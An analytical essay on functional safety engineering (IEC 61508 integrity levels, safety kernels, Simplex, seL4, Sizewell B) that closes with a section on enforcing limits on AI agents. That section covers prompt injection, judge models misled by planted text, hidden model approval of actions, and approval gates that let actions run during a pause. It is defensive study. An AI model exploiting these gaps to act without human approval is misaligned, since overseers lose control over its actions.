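SIL 1 begins at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a company claims that its control system fails less often than that, it is relying on the control system for safety and must develop it as a safety-related system. Without this rule, a company could avoid buying protection by declaring its ordinary software extremely reliable, much as AECL did in its 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25.

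Even the modest figure of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour needs evidence. By the 3/T bound, supporting it with failure-free operation alone would take 300,000 hours. A designer who lacks that evidence can assume a higher rate, such as one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, and make the protection correspondingly more reliable. The safety function would then face nearly nine demands a year, which puts it in high-demand mode.

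These conditions also give designers a reason to separate the two systems. Separation lets them develop the control software by ordinary methods and change it whenever production needs it, because nobody relies on it to prevent the accident. Without separation, every change to the control software may affect safety.

### Several functions on one computer

A safety controller often does other work as well. For example, the programmable logic controller that checks a guard might also count products and draw a display. Under clause 11.2.2 of IEC 61511-1 (2003), any hardware or software that can harm a safety function, in normal running or after a fault, counts as part of the safety system and must meet the requirements for the highest SIL. Under clause 11.2.3, a device that performs safety functions of different SILs must also meet the requirements for the highest one, unless the designers show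 that the lower-SIL functions cannot harm the higher-SIL ones.

Engineers call this property *non-interference*. Without it, the display code on a SIL 2 guard controller would have to meet SIL 2 development requirements.

Annex F in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 divides the problem into spatial and temporal independence. Spatial independence means that one piece of software cannot alter the memory another relies on. For example, a display routine that writes past the end of its own memory could overwrite the value that records an open guard. Temporal independence means that one piece cannot take the processor time another needs. If the counting routine gets stuck in a loop, the guard check may never run. The Therac-25's tasks shared variables and did not wait for each other, so they had little protection of either kind.

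Non-interference also has to cover people. A note in the 2003 edition includes programming access in its definition of adequate independence, so being able to edit the ordinary functions must not let an engineer cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The Triton attack showed the risk of programming access, because the attackers reached the safety controllers through the computer used to program them.

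### Grading software by methods

According to the introduction to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, developers can treat the target failure figure for a safety integrity level (SIL) as achieved if they have met all the requirements for that SIL. The standard does not require anyone to measure the failure rate of software. The SIL therefore determines which methods developers must use and how thoroughly to apply them.

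The tables in Parts 2 and 3 grade each method at each SIL as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, without a recommendation, or not recommended. Developers who skip a highly recommended method have to explain why. In the hardware design table that Lundteigen reproduces, project management and documentation are mandatory at every SIL, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. Designers must also choose at least one method from a list that includes simulation, inspections and formal mathematical specification. For software, a suitable programming language is highly recommended at every SIL. Programmers should avoid features that are hard to check, such as pointers and unconditional jumps.

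Part 3 also requires developers to write a software safety specification, design the structure, divide it into modules, write the code, and then test the modules, the combined program and the complete system, in that order. They must check each stage against the one before. This would have caught AECL's lack of a proper test plan, but it protects less well against a wrong specification, because the error carries through to every later stage.

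Under IEC 61508, a SIL 3 function in low-demand mode may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and its software counts as meeting that figure if the developers worked in the approved way. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to the aviation guidance applies equally here, because following good practice falls far short of demonstrating a failure rate. Lundteigen defends the standard on the grounds that engineers calculate failure figures for hardware and use the SIL to decide how much care to take with everything the calculation leaves out. That is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but the failure figure for software is still an assumption.

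The hardware requirements rely more on measurement, though not entirely. Designers must calculate the probability of random hardware failure and also provide a minimum amount of redundancy. On one of the two permitted routes, a SIL 3 function has to keep working after one hardware fault and a SIL 4 function after two. This route also requires failure rates from real use. The certification company exida suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years to accumulate. A later software or hardware upgrade can invalidate those records.

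### Independent assessors

The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, in which people outside the project judge whether the work meets the requirements. In the 2010 edition, the required independence rises with the SIL, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. At the levels between, a complex or novel design is a reason to choose a more independent assessor. In IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, a normative annex sets minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and audit as well as for assessment.

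Lundteigen lists the five occasions that IEC 61511 proposes for an assessment: twice during design, before start-up, at intervals during operation, and before dismantling. The assessments before start-up and during operation are mandatory. The two during design are optional, although mistakes found later cost more to correct.

For a typical assessment, one or two assessors spend a few days preparing and one or two days on site. They interview staff and spot-check the main documents. They could easily discover that nobody had included software errors in a fault tree, but they would be unlikely to find a counter that returns to zero on every 256th pass.

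### Control and safety in process plants

IEC 61511 distinguishes the *basic process control system*, which runs the plant, from the *safety instrumented system*, which contains the sensors, controllers and valves that perform the safety functions. A plant's owner may count the control system as one layer of protection, for instance because it raises an alarm and an operator responds. But under clause 9.4.2 of the 2003 edition, the risk reduction factor claimed for a control system that was not built to either standard must be below 10. To claim more, the owner has to build the system to the standard.

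The limit is again where SIL 1 begins, and the credit may have to be lower still. A note to the clause points out that the control system may have caused the event. If the pressure in the vessel rose because the controller froze, the controller will probably not raise the alarm either.

Sharing a device between the two systems creates the same difficulty. Suppose the control system and the shutdown function on the vessel read the same pressure sensor, and one in ten of the control system's dangerous failures happens because this sensor sticks at a normal reading. Once in 100 years, the pressure will climb without triggering the shutdown function, and only the relief valve will protect the vessel. The valve fails once in 100 demands, so this path alone would cause a rupture once in 10,000 years. With the other failures included, the vessel would rupture about once in 8,500 years, although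 the owner had accepted only one rupture in 50,000 years.

Clause 11.2.10 of the 2003 edition prohibits this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, which it would not be for this vessel.

### The dispute over integrated systems

Manufacturers now sell control and safety equipment as a single package, and engineers disagree about how much the two may share. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance for plant owners, describes four designs:

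| Design | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing. Each has its own controllers, network and programming computer, often from a different supplier |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes a programming computer, but not a controller |
| Common | One controller, which may contain separate processors for the two jobs |

In 2017, "integrated" designs were becoming more widespread, while "common" designs were still rare. Products for all four types of design had certificates under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

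The Association lists five reasons for keeping the control and safety systems separate. Separation reduces shared failures, leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it against intruders, and reduces the analysis needed.

The best argument for integration is that it makes manufacturers deal with shared failures explicitly. Owners of air-gapped systems tend to assume that equipment from two suppliers will fail independently, and may never check. The manufacturer of an integrated system knows that both halves come from the same company, so it usually builds them with different hardware and software, and an outside certifier checks the result. Knight and Leveson's experiment supports part of this argument, since it showed that separate teams can make mistakes that coincide.

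But a certificate covers the product as it leaves the factory, and much of the risk arises later. The same engineer may configure both halves of an integrated system, repeat the same misunderstanding of the process in each, and test both from the same document. The Association recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures to prevent this. It also considers that the security risk rises with the degree of integration, and a shared programming computer gives an intruder one route to both systems.

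The Association gives no failure records for the four designs, so the dispute rests mostly on reasoning about causes. On that basis, integrated systems with separate controllers look defensible if the owner also keeps the people and the programming access separate. A common controller is harder to defend because the control code changes often and may run on the same processor as the safety code. The Association accepts that independence is harder to demonstrate in that design, even with certification.

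### Independence without a hardware requirement

Neither standard requires a hardware interlock. Clause 11.2.4 of IEC 61511-1 (2003) requires an ordinary control system to be separate from and independent of the safety system only "to the extent that the functional integrity" of the safety system is not compromised. Its notes allow the two systems to exchange information and share devices if the designers show that a control system failure cannot defeat a safety function.

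Clause 11.2.8 of the same edition comes closest to requiring hardware. It calls for a manual means of operating the final equipment, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the safety system's controller, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also permits *fail safe* design but does not require it. IEC considered the concept unsuitable as a general rule for equipment of such varied complexity.

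A guard check that runs in software can therefore comply with the standard. The designer might put it on a second controller with its own switch and contactor, develop its program by the methods for the required SIL, and have an assessor examine the argument that it is independent of the controller that runs the rollers. If the check runs inside the roller controller instead, the check and any other code that could interfere with it have to meet the requirements for safety-related software. Either way, the designer has to show that the check keeps working when the failures it is meant to catch occur.

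The Therac-25 would have failed that test, because no analysis showed that its turntable check would keep working despite an error elsewhere in the program. A second computer with its own turntable sensor might have passed, though the argument for a wired interlock would have been much simpler.

### Artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition rates artificial intelligence only as a way for software to correct faults. A table in Part 3 makes no recommendation about this use at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. That is a strong warning, but developers may still use the method if they justify it. The rating does not apply to the use of AI in a machine's ordinary control system.

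ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, considers three uses separately:

- AI performs part of a safety function.
- Conventional safety functions protect people from equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to design safety functions.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. They cannot identify such methods for class III.

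The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only if it also meets the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft provides no way for class III software to comply, although a note allows a SIL for the hardware that runs it. The summary of changes in IEC's later entry for Part 1 describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of scope, with references to guidance elsewhere.

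Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which is still being developed, according to its catalogue entries. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, on examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, on guidance, covers the same three uses as the 2024 report. BSI, Britain's standards body, describes the scope as covering all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning and general remarks on how security threats can affect safety.

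Existing theory covers conventional protection around an AI controller. The AI is the control system, and it can stay outside the standard if its designers meet the four conditions that apply to any ordinary control system. The hardest condition is likely to be demonstrating a failure rate, because a model's behaviour may change with its inputs in ways that past operation does not reveal. Designers can avoid this problem by assuming that the AI fails often.

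Suppose an AI control system fails dangerously once a day, and the owner accepts one accident in 10,000 years. If the safety function breaks down unnoticed, an accident will follow within about a day, so accidents will happen about as often as the safety function breaks down. The safety function may therefore fail dangerously no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, close to the strictest end of SIL 3. Improving the AI to one dangerous failure a week would hardly change that figure, since a broken safety function would still almost always lead to an accident before a yearly inspection found it.

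## When software may carry a safety function

IEC 61508 allows software to perform a safety function under strict conditions, and many engineers would rather meet those conditions than install relays. Cost is one reason, though the better arguments for software concern safety. Malm and colleagues describe a trend in machinery towards replacing "iron" with "brains" to save money. For example, a pipeline can have thinner walls if a computer controls the pressure well. Leveson's criticism of missing hardware protection applies fully to that pipeline, since a thick wall would have held whatever the program did.

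### The case for software protection

Some hazards are too complicated for a switch to prevent. Whether a mobile crane tips over depends on the weight of the load and on the length and angle of the boom, so a device that prevents tipping has to calculate the combined effect of all three. Malm and colleagues list crane stability, speed limits for robots and collision avoidance for driverless vehicles among the more complex safety functions.

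A computer can also keep testing its own memory and processor and shut down if it finds a fault, whereas a relay with welded contacts may appear to work until it is needed. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) describes the record of the CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that began using computers in the early 1980s to decide when to trip (shut down) the reactor. By 1991 these computers had run for 288 computer-years, and every computer failure had been safe, while about one in four failures in the conventional parts of the system was potentially unsafe. No computer failure had caused an unnecessary shutdown.

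By the 3/T bound, 288 years without an unsafe failure suggest that each computer fails unsafely less than about once in 96 years. But a computer that waits for emergencies rarely runs the code that responds to them, so the CANDU record is good evidence about broken components but weak evidence about errors in the program. Littlewood and colleagues see great potential for computers to improve safety, but consider the operating record far too small to show that any such system is free of dangerous design faults. Littlewood chaired the study group that produced the report, and he and Strigini had already calculated how little one can prove by testing.

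Software is easy to change, but a corrected program can be worse than the old one, whereas replacing a part of a bridge with a stronger one usually makes the bridge stronger. Engineers once made a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing. It contained a fault that cut off long-distance calls on the eastern seaboard for several hours.

Leveson argues from a different record. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she credits simple mechanical systems and three principles with preventing accidental nuclear detonations:

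- *Isolation* keeps electrical energy away from the detonators.
- *Incompatibility* means that the arming signal is one that no ordinary fault would imitate.
- *Inoperability* means that an accident such as a fire disables vital parts before it breaks down the barriers.

These principles suit a weapon, which can stay locked for decades because it is almost never meant to detonate. They work less well for a crane, which lifts loads all day when only some of the lifts are dangerous. Where protection requires calculation, the designer's best option is to reduce the amount of software it depends on.

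### Safety kernels

Security engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to protect secrets on computers that ran programs nobody could fully check. In 1972 an American advisory group, the Anderson Panel, recommended a *reference monitor*, a single isolated mechanism that controls all access to data. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, gives three requirements for it:

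- *Correctness* means that it enforces the rules properly, and is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.
- *Complete mediation* means that every access passes through it and no route goes around it.
- *Tamper resistance* means that it protects itself from unauthorised changes.

A *security kernel* is an operating system stripped down to what it needs to meet these requirements, so nobody has to trust the rest of the software to keep the secrets.

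Rushby (1989) asked in *Kernels for Safety?* whether the same structure could prevent accidents. He concluded that a kernel can guarantee against certain faults of commission, meaning unwanted actions, but not against faults of omission, in which the software fails to do what it should.

A kernel influences other programs only by blocking their actions. If the only route to a drug pump's motor runs through a kernel that rejects any command above 5 milligrams an hour, no error elsewhere in the pump's software can make the pump exceed that limit. But the kernel cannot make the software deliver a dose when the patient needs one, and it cannot detect that a permitted dose contains the wrong drug. It can enforce "never do X" if it can detect X from the command and trustworthy data. It can also enforce an order of steps. In Rushby's example of "ready, aim, fire", it can prevent firing before aiming,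 but it cannot ensure that the aim is good.

This limitation matters because many safety functions require an action, such as shutting down a reactor. Designers can often avoid the limitation by making the safe state the result of doing nothing. Rushby takes an example from Leveson, a program that compares a reactor's measurements with their limits. The obvious version starts with every measurement marked as normal and marks those beyond their limits as tripped. If it stalls halfway, the unchecked measurements stay marked as normal and the reactor may keep running. A safer version starts with every measurement marked as tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limits. If that version stalls, the reactor shuts down, even if it didn't need to.

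*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) gives two conditions that a kernel must meet to enforce a safety rule. The kernel must control everything the rule refers to, and no sequence of operations inside or outside the kernel may break the rule. The main rule for traffic lights is that at least one of any two conflicting directions must show red.

The source code of a traffic light controller can exceed 10 megabytes, so a small kernel gives engineers much less code to check rigorously. Traffic lights already have a hardware monitor outside the controller, which forces them into a safe flashing mode if it detects a dangerous condition. Ammann proposed adding a kernel and keeping the monitor, because they catch different faults:

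| Fault | Kernel inside the controller | Hardware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The program requests green in two conflicting directions | Blocks the request before any lamp changes | Detects the conflict and forces the lights to flash |
| A short circuit lights a second green lamp | Cannot prevent it | Detects the conflict and forces the lights to flash |
| The program waits 5 seconds before a conflicting green, at a junction that needs 6 | Blocks the change | Accepts it, because its limit is 2.6 seconds at every junction |
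| The power supply dips or fails | Cannot prevent it | Forces a safe state |

The short circuit breaks Ammann's first condition, because the kernel controls the commands to the lamps but not the wiring. The kernel can log each blocked request as a software fault, whereas the Therac-20's fuses prevented overdoses without revealing the bug.

A kernel still has to be correct. Rushby describes a system for authorising the release of weapons that required many independent code sequences. Its analysts concluded that the chance of an accidental authorisation was less than 2⁻⁴²⁹, or about 10⁻¹²⁹. But if a single bit in the processor was stuck at 0, every comparison would succeed, whatever codes had arrived. The rules a kernel enforces can also be wrong. Rushby cites a study of 197 potentially significant or catastrophic faults that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Three were coding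 errors, and the other 194 came from the specifications of functions and interfaces.

Researchers at the University of Virginia developed safety kernels for real equipment. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight drew on their work on an experimental device for brain surgery and expected that a kernel would generally have to work alongside a large amount of unreliable software. *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, a dissertation from the same university, used a magnetic surgical system and the university's research reactor as case studies and found that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of rules about how such devices operate. Neither abstract gives a failure rate in service.

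### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

A kernel that only blocks bad commands is enough for a machine that can safely stop, but an aircraft also needs good commands to keep flying. Lui Sha's *Simplex* architecture, published in 2001, provides a fallback. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, which keeps the safety of the first and adds the features of the second.

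Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle by sorting a list. Bubble sort is a slow method that is simple enough to prove correct. Suppose that there is also a much faster program that nobody can verify. A safe design uses both:

1. The fast program rearranges the list through a small verified routine, which does not let it add, change or delete items.
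2. When it finishes, the routine checks that the items are in order.
3. If they are, the system uses the result.
4. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort does the job.

The final answer is correct whatever the fast program does. Checking that a thousand items are in order takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take 499,500. The first step is a form of complete mediation. Without it, the fast program could pass the check by returning a thousand copies of the same item.

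With a moving machine, it is often impossible to check whether a command is correct. Sha's rule instead asks whether the simple controller could still recover after it:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switch works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could keep the machine stable from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is not the best one.
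4. If it could not, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a driverless trolley approaches a buffer at up to 4 metres per second, and its simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping from full speed takes v²/2a = 16/4 = 4 metres. If the switch decides every tenth of a second, the trolley can travel another 0.4 metres between decisions, so the switch must hand over to the controller while at least 4.4 metres remain. If it handed over with 3 metres left, a trolley at full speed would hit the buffer even if the brake had been perfectly verified.

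The calculation also depends on the brakes. If a wet rail halves the braking, the trolley needs 8 metres to stop and would hit the buffer even if every program worked as specified. Sha requires designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the switch or the simple controller, that the simple controller runs in time, and that it works despite all the faults they have considered. Designers also need an accurate description of the machine, including its braking on a wet rail.

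Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement *run-time assurance*. A trusted monitor limits a component while it operates, because nobody could establish enough confidence in the component beforehand. Sha gives the example of a flight guidance system certified only to Level C that sends commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level.

His other example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. This assurance is weaker than in the sorting example because Sha relies on the older laws' long service, on a different aircraft, rather than on a proof.

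### Partitions and the seL4 proofs

Kernels and Simplex both require that faults in the complex software cannot reach the simple part. Aircraft traditionally used separate computers for this. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes how the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management system each had their own computers and generally exchanged only sensor and control data. A fault in one function therefore had little chance of spreading.

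A designer who combines these functions on one computer needs an operating system that keeps them apart. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) models a secure system as a set of physically separate components, with trusted functions controlling what passes between them. A kernel can reproduce that separation on a single processor by giving each function a *partition* with its own memory and share of processor time, which provides the spatial and temporal independence that IEC 61508 describes. Fixed time slots are predictable but wasteful, because each must be long enough for the worst case and a busy partition cannot use an idle one's time.

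The partitions are only as reliable as the kernel. Klein et al. (2014) point out that nothing protects a computer from faults in the kernel itself, so every bug there can potentially cause arbitrary damage. They reduced this risk with seL4, a kernel small enough to verify by mathematical proof. Its developers and other researchers have proved several things about it:

- *The C code follows its specification.* According to microkerneldude, a blog by seL4 developer Gernot Heiser, this rules out attacks that use stack overflows or malformed inputs to take over the kernel.
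- *The compiled program keeps the properties proved for the C code.* This removes the need to trust the compiler. RISC-V was the first 64-bit processor architecture for which the developers completed this proof.
- *The kernel enforces access control.* *seL4 Enforces Integrity* proves an upper limit on what a program can write to, and another on how its authority to access things can change.

A computer checked the access control proof, which reduces the risk, raised by Littlewood and Strigini, that a proof contains errors. But the seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as the developers modelled it, and that the start-up code and some low-level code are correct. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy. The access control proofs do not guarantee that each partition gets its processor time when it needs it.

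If engineers rebuilt the Therac-25's software on seL4 and let only one small program switch on the beam, the right configuration would stop other tasks from overwriting that program's private variables or reaching the beam by another route. But the kernel proofs would not show that the program checked the turntable properly. The Yakima fault was in the check itself, so the same counter could still return to zero inside its protected partition.

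### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, relies partly on software to shut down its reactor. Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament, describes a plan for two protection systems. The primary system, based on computers, would protect against all faults. The secondary system, without computers, would protect against only the more likely ones, so the software would have no backup for the rarest faults.

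Suppose a common fault happens once a year, a rare one happens once in 10,000 years, and each protection fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two protections fail independently, both will fail during the common fault once in a million years. Only the software protects against the rare fault, which will get past it once in 10 million years. So the design can tolerate software with a fairly ordinary failure rate.

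According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable *safety case*, meaning the arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part of this evidence, an analysis of the finished code without running it. Two Nuclear Electric engineers also presented a paper on showing that the memory chips' contents matched the source code. The compiler proof for seL4 closes the same gap between source and machine code.

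The primary system has four redundant channels, and any two can order each protective action. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that the common mode failure rates assigned by the assessors, not random failures, limited the reliability claimed for either system. Accounts of the licensing usually put the accepted failure rate for the primary system's software at one in 1,000 demands, after an original target of one in 10,000. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 claim with 95 percent confidence, and a test rig can generate that many.

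Littlewood and colleagues concluded that only modest levels of software reliability can be demonstrated, and recommended that safety cases across the nuclear industry not need more. They also rejected claims of extremely high reliability that depend on two different software systems failing independently. The inspectorate generally wanted any safety-related computer to operate under a separate safety system, though the second system could also use computers. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, by Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, discusses Canada's requirement that a nuclear plant's safety systems be completely separate from its control systems.

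Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since accepted a similar combination. The developer of one proposed reactor found significant shortfalls in the evidence that its computer platform had been developed well, and planned further work to correct them. ONR judged that the reactor's hardware-based secondary protection system provided adequate diversity. However, a later report for ONR found too little guidance on producing realistic failure figures for software, and warned that software failures could artificially dominate the results of a plant's risk model.

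### What hardware interlocks cost

Hardware interlocks can stop a machine when nothing is wrong. If each of four sensors gives a false alarm once a year, and any one of them can shut down a plant, the plant will have four needless shutdowns a year. If a shutdown requires alarms from two sensors, and repairs take eight hours, a needless shutdown happens only when a second sensor gives a false alarm during the repair of the first, about once in 90 years. Engineers can build this two-sensor rule from relays, but software makes it easier to combine the rule with checks that find the faulty sensor.

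Hardware limits are also inflexible. A traffic light's monitor has to be lenient everywhere because drivers would not tolerate long delays at every junction, whereas the controller's software has the right delay for each direction.

People also bypass interlocks that get in their way. A 2006 survey by the German accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed about 37 percent of protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or from time to time. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from questionnaires rather than inspections and covers one industry.

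Even a much lower rate of bypassing matters more than the quality of the switch. Suppose an interlock fails on 1 percent of demands when it is in use, and someone has bypassed it on one machine in ten. Across all the machines, the protection fails on about 11 percent of demands (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). Halving the interlock's own 1 percent failure rate would reduce this only to about 10.5 percent.

Software can remove some of the reasons for defeating an interlock. If opening a guard stops the rollers, an operator cannot watch them turn while setting up the machine and may tape the switch down. A program could let the rollers turn at a harmless speed while the guard is open, as long as something reliable enforces that speed. But people can defeat software limits too, by changing a setting or borrowing a password, and a supervisor is less likely to notice this than a taped switch.

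### What the accepted cases had in common

Software protection systems approved in the nuclear industry usually had a narrow job. At the CANDU plants and Sizewell B, the computers decided when to act against a fault, while other equipment ran the plant. Designers could therefore examine the protection software far more closely than they could have examined all the plant's software.

The protection could also put the reactors in a safe state when its own equipment failed. Self-checks and watchdogs at the CANDU plants detected broken parts and turned potentially dangerous failures into safe ones. At Sizewell B, a different kind of protection covered the faults most likely to require the software to act, and the software's claimed reliability was low enough to check by testing. The inspectorate could withhold consent until it had seen the evidence.

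The Boeing 777 meets fewer of these conditions. It cannot stop in mid-air, its software controls the flight, and nobody could have shown by testing that the software fails as rarely as 10⁻⁹ times per hour. To approve the aircraft, regulators had to rely much more on how Boeing developed and checked the software. The aircraft also had redundant hardware and an older, simpler set of control laws to fall back on.

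## Where the limits on an AI agent are enforced

An AI agent's action passes through several stages before it changes anything. The model writes a tool call, the harness runs it, the operating system opens a file or a network connection, and a remote server often fulfills the request. Designers can put an enforcement point, which stops forbidden actions, at any of these stages.

Suppose that a company uses an agent to tidy its test files, and the agent must never delete the customer database. The company could write that rule into the agent's instructions, or it could keep a copy of the database on a disk in a locked cupboard. Five other enforcement points lie between these extremes:

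| Enforcement point | What it shares with the model | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model itself, which has to read and apply them | The model misapplies them, or other text overrides them |
| Trained refusal | The model itself, whose training produced the habit | The harmful action looks harmless, or the model had little safety training |
| A second model as judge | The same kind of technology, and usually some of the same text | Text that misleads both models, or missing context |
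| Harness rules | The computer, and often the same running program | An error in the code, an action that no rule covers, or a route around the harness |
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer and its operating system | A wrong setting, a fault in the operating system, or misuse of a permitted channel |
| Server-side access rights | The password or other credential that the agent uses | A credential with too many rights, or a route into the server that lacks the limit |
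| Physical limits | Usually only the people who set them up | A worn part, a backup left connected, or a person who bypasses the limit |

Limits further from the model are more independent of it, but they are enforced with less information. For example, a written instruction can refer to what the user wants, but a server receives only a request to delete a particular item.

### Inside the model

Written instructions are text that the harness gives the model with each task, such as "never delete data unless the user asks". The model processes this text in the same way as the user's request and any documents it reads, and nothing forces it to follow one rather than another. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker takes advantage of this by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) argues that written safety rules give no protection once an attacker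 controls the model, because the rules exist only inside the compromised system. The model can also misapply a rule even without an attacker.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training still has an effect if someone leaves out the safety instructions. Fokou tried a range of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the three models proposed a harmful action, with or without written safety rules. In a brief manual test, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, proposed deleting files. Trained refusal alone stopped every attack on the first three models, so the tests cannot show whether written rules added any protection.

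Refusal also depends on the model recognising harm. A deletion that looks like an ordinary step in a repair may not trigger it.

### A second model as judge

Some harnesses send each proposed action to a second model, which approves or rejects it. The second model can take into account circumstances that no fixed rule anticipates, such as whether a file looks important. But text that misleads the agent may mislead the second model too.

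Suppose that planted text leads an agent to propose a harmful action in one task in 1,000, and that the judge misses one harmful action in 100. If these failures were independent, a harmful action would get through once in 100,000 tasks. But if half of the texts that mislead the agent also mislead the judge, the planted text is a common cause of both failures, and a harmful action gets through about once in 2,000 tasks.

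Users may not know when a model is approving an agent's actions for them. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", the chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model had approved the call, although they could not inspect the code. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. OpenAI's Codex had a similar reviewer, but its setting was visible and off by default.

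### Rules in the harness

A harness rule is ordinary code, such as a check that rejects any attempt to write to a system folder. It always gives the same result for the same call, and no wording can change that result. Michael and Roesner call this deterministic enforcement.

The survey collected 30 proposals between April and early June 2026 by starting from influential papers on agent security and following the citations. It excluded nine that did not cover agents with tools, did not let individual users set permissions, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source project.

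Twelve of the 21 systems, or 57 percent, enforce their permissions deterministically, three of them by asking the user to decide. Michael and Roesner did not count systems in which a model writes the enforcement code as deterministic, because the model may write it differently each time and planted text may influence it. Their sample is not random, so the 57 percent describes these proposals, not agents in general use.

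Eleven systems express their permissions in a formal notation, but none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Such a proof matters because deterministic code can be consistently wrong, as the Therac-25's turntable check was. Michael and Roesner recommend starting verification with the enforcement code, since it is a small part of any agent and everything else depends on it. Safety kernel designers use the same reasoning.

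Even a correct rule applies only to what it inspects. If an agent saves a harmful script to disk and then runs it, a rule that examines commands checks the instruction to run the file but not the harmful steps inside it.

### Approval gates that leak

An *approval gate* pauses an agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six open-source frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses, to test whether everything else stops during the pause.

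Khan first set out what users would reasonably expect. No controlled action should happen before the decision, and a rejected action should never happen. No action should repeat when a run resumes, and none should happen after a cancellation or time limit. The frameworks' makers do not formally promise all this, so Khan calls the difference a contract mismatch and leaves open whether each case is a bug.

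His first tests used no AI model. Each was a tiny workflow that recorded exactly when an action took effect. The most serious failure went like this:

1. The agent's plan contains two steps that can run at the same time. One asks a person for approval, and the other sends a payment.
2. The framework starts both.
3. The approval request pauses its own branch of the plan.
4. The payment goes out on the other branch while the person is still reading the request.
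5. The person rejects the plan, but the money has already gone.

All five frameworks with an approval gate behaved this way: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, has no gate because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. In these, all 577 actions that ran alongside the gate in the same step took effect during the pause, and none of the 363 placed after the gate did.

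A developer could therefore prevent the leak by giving every sensitive action its own approval check. But in many agents the model chooses which calls to make together, and an operator who requires approval for refunds expects refunds to wait for that approval however the framework schedules its work.

Cancellation had a similar weakness. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

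Khan connected four real models to LangGraph to measure how often they would trigger the approval leak. He ran each model 100 times on each of three tasks that tended to produce parallel plans.

| Model | Runs | Action took effect during the pause | Same runs with Khan's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 300 | 0 | 0 |
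| Total | 1,200 | 215 | 0 |

Whenever a model put the sensitive call and another call in the same turn, the action took effect during the pause. The overall rate of 18 percent therefore reflects how often these models combine calls this way on these tasks. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that Khan did not write, none of the 71 batches with a sensitive action contained a harmless lookup. But on five tasks that need two sensitive actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The failure is probably rare in some kinds of work and almost certain in others. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding.

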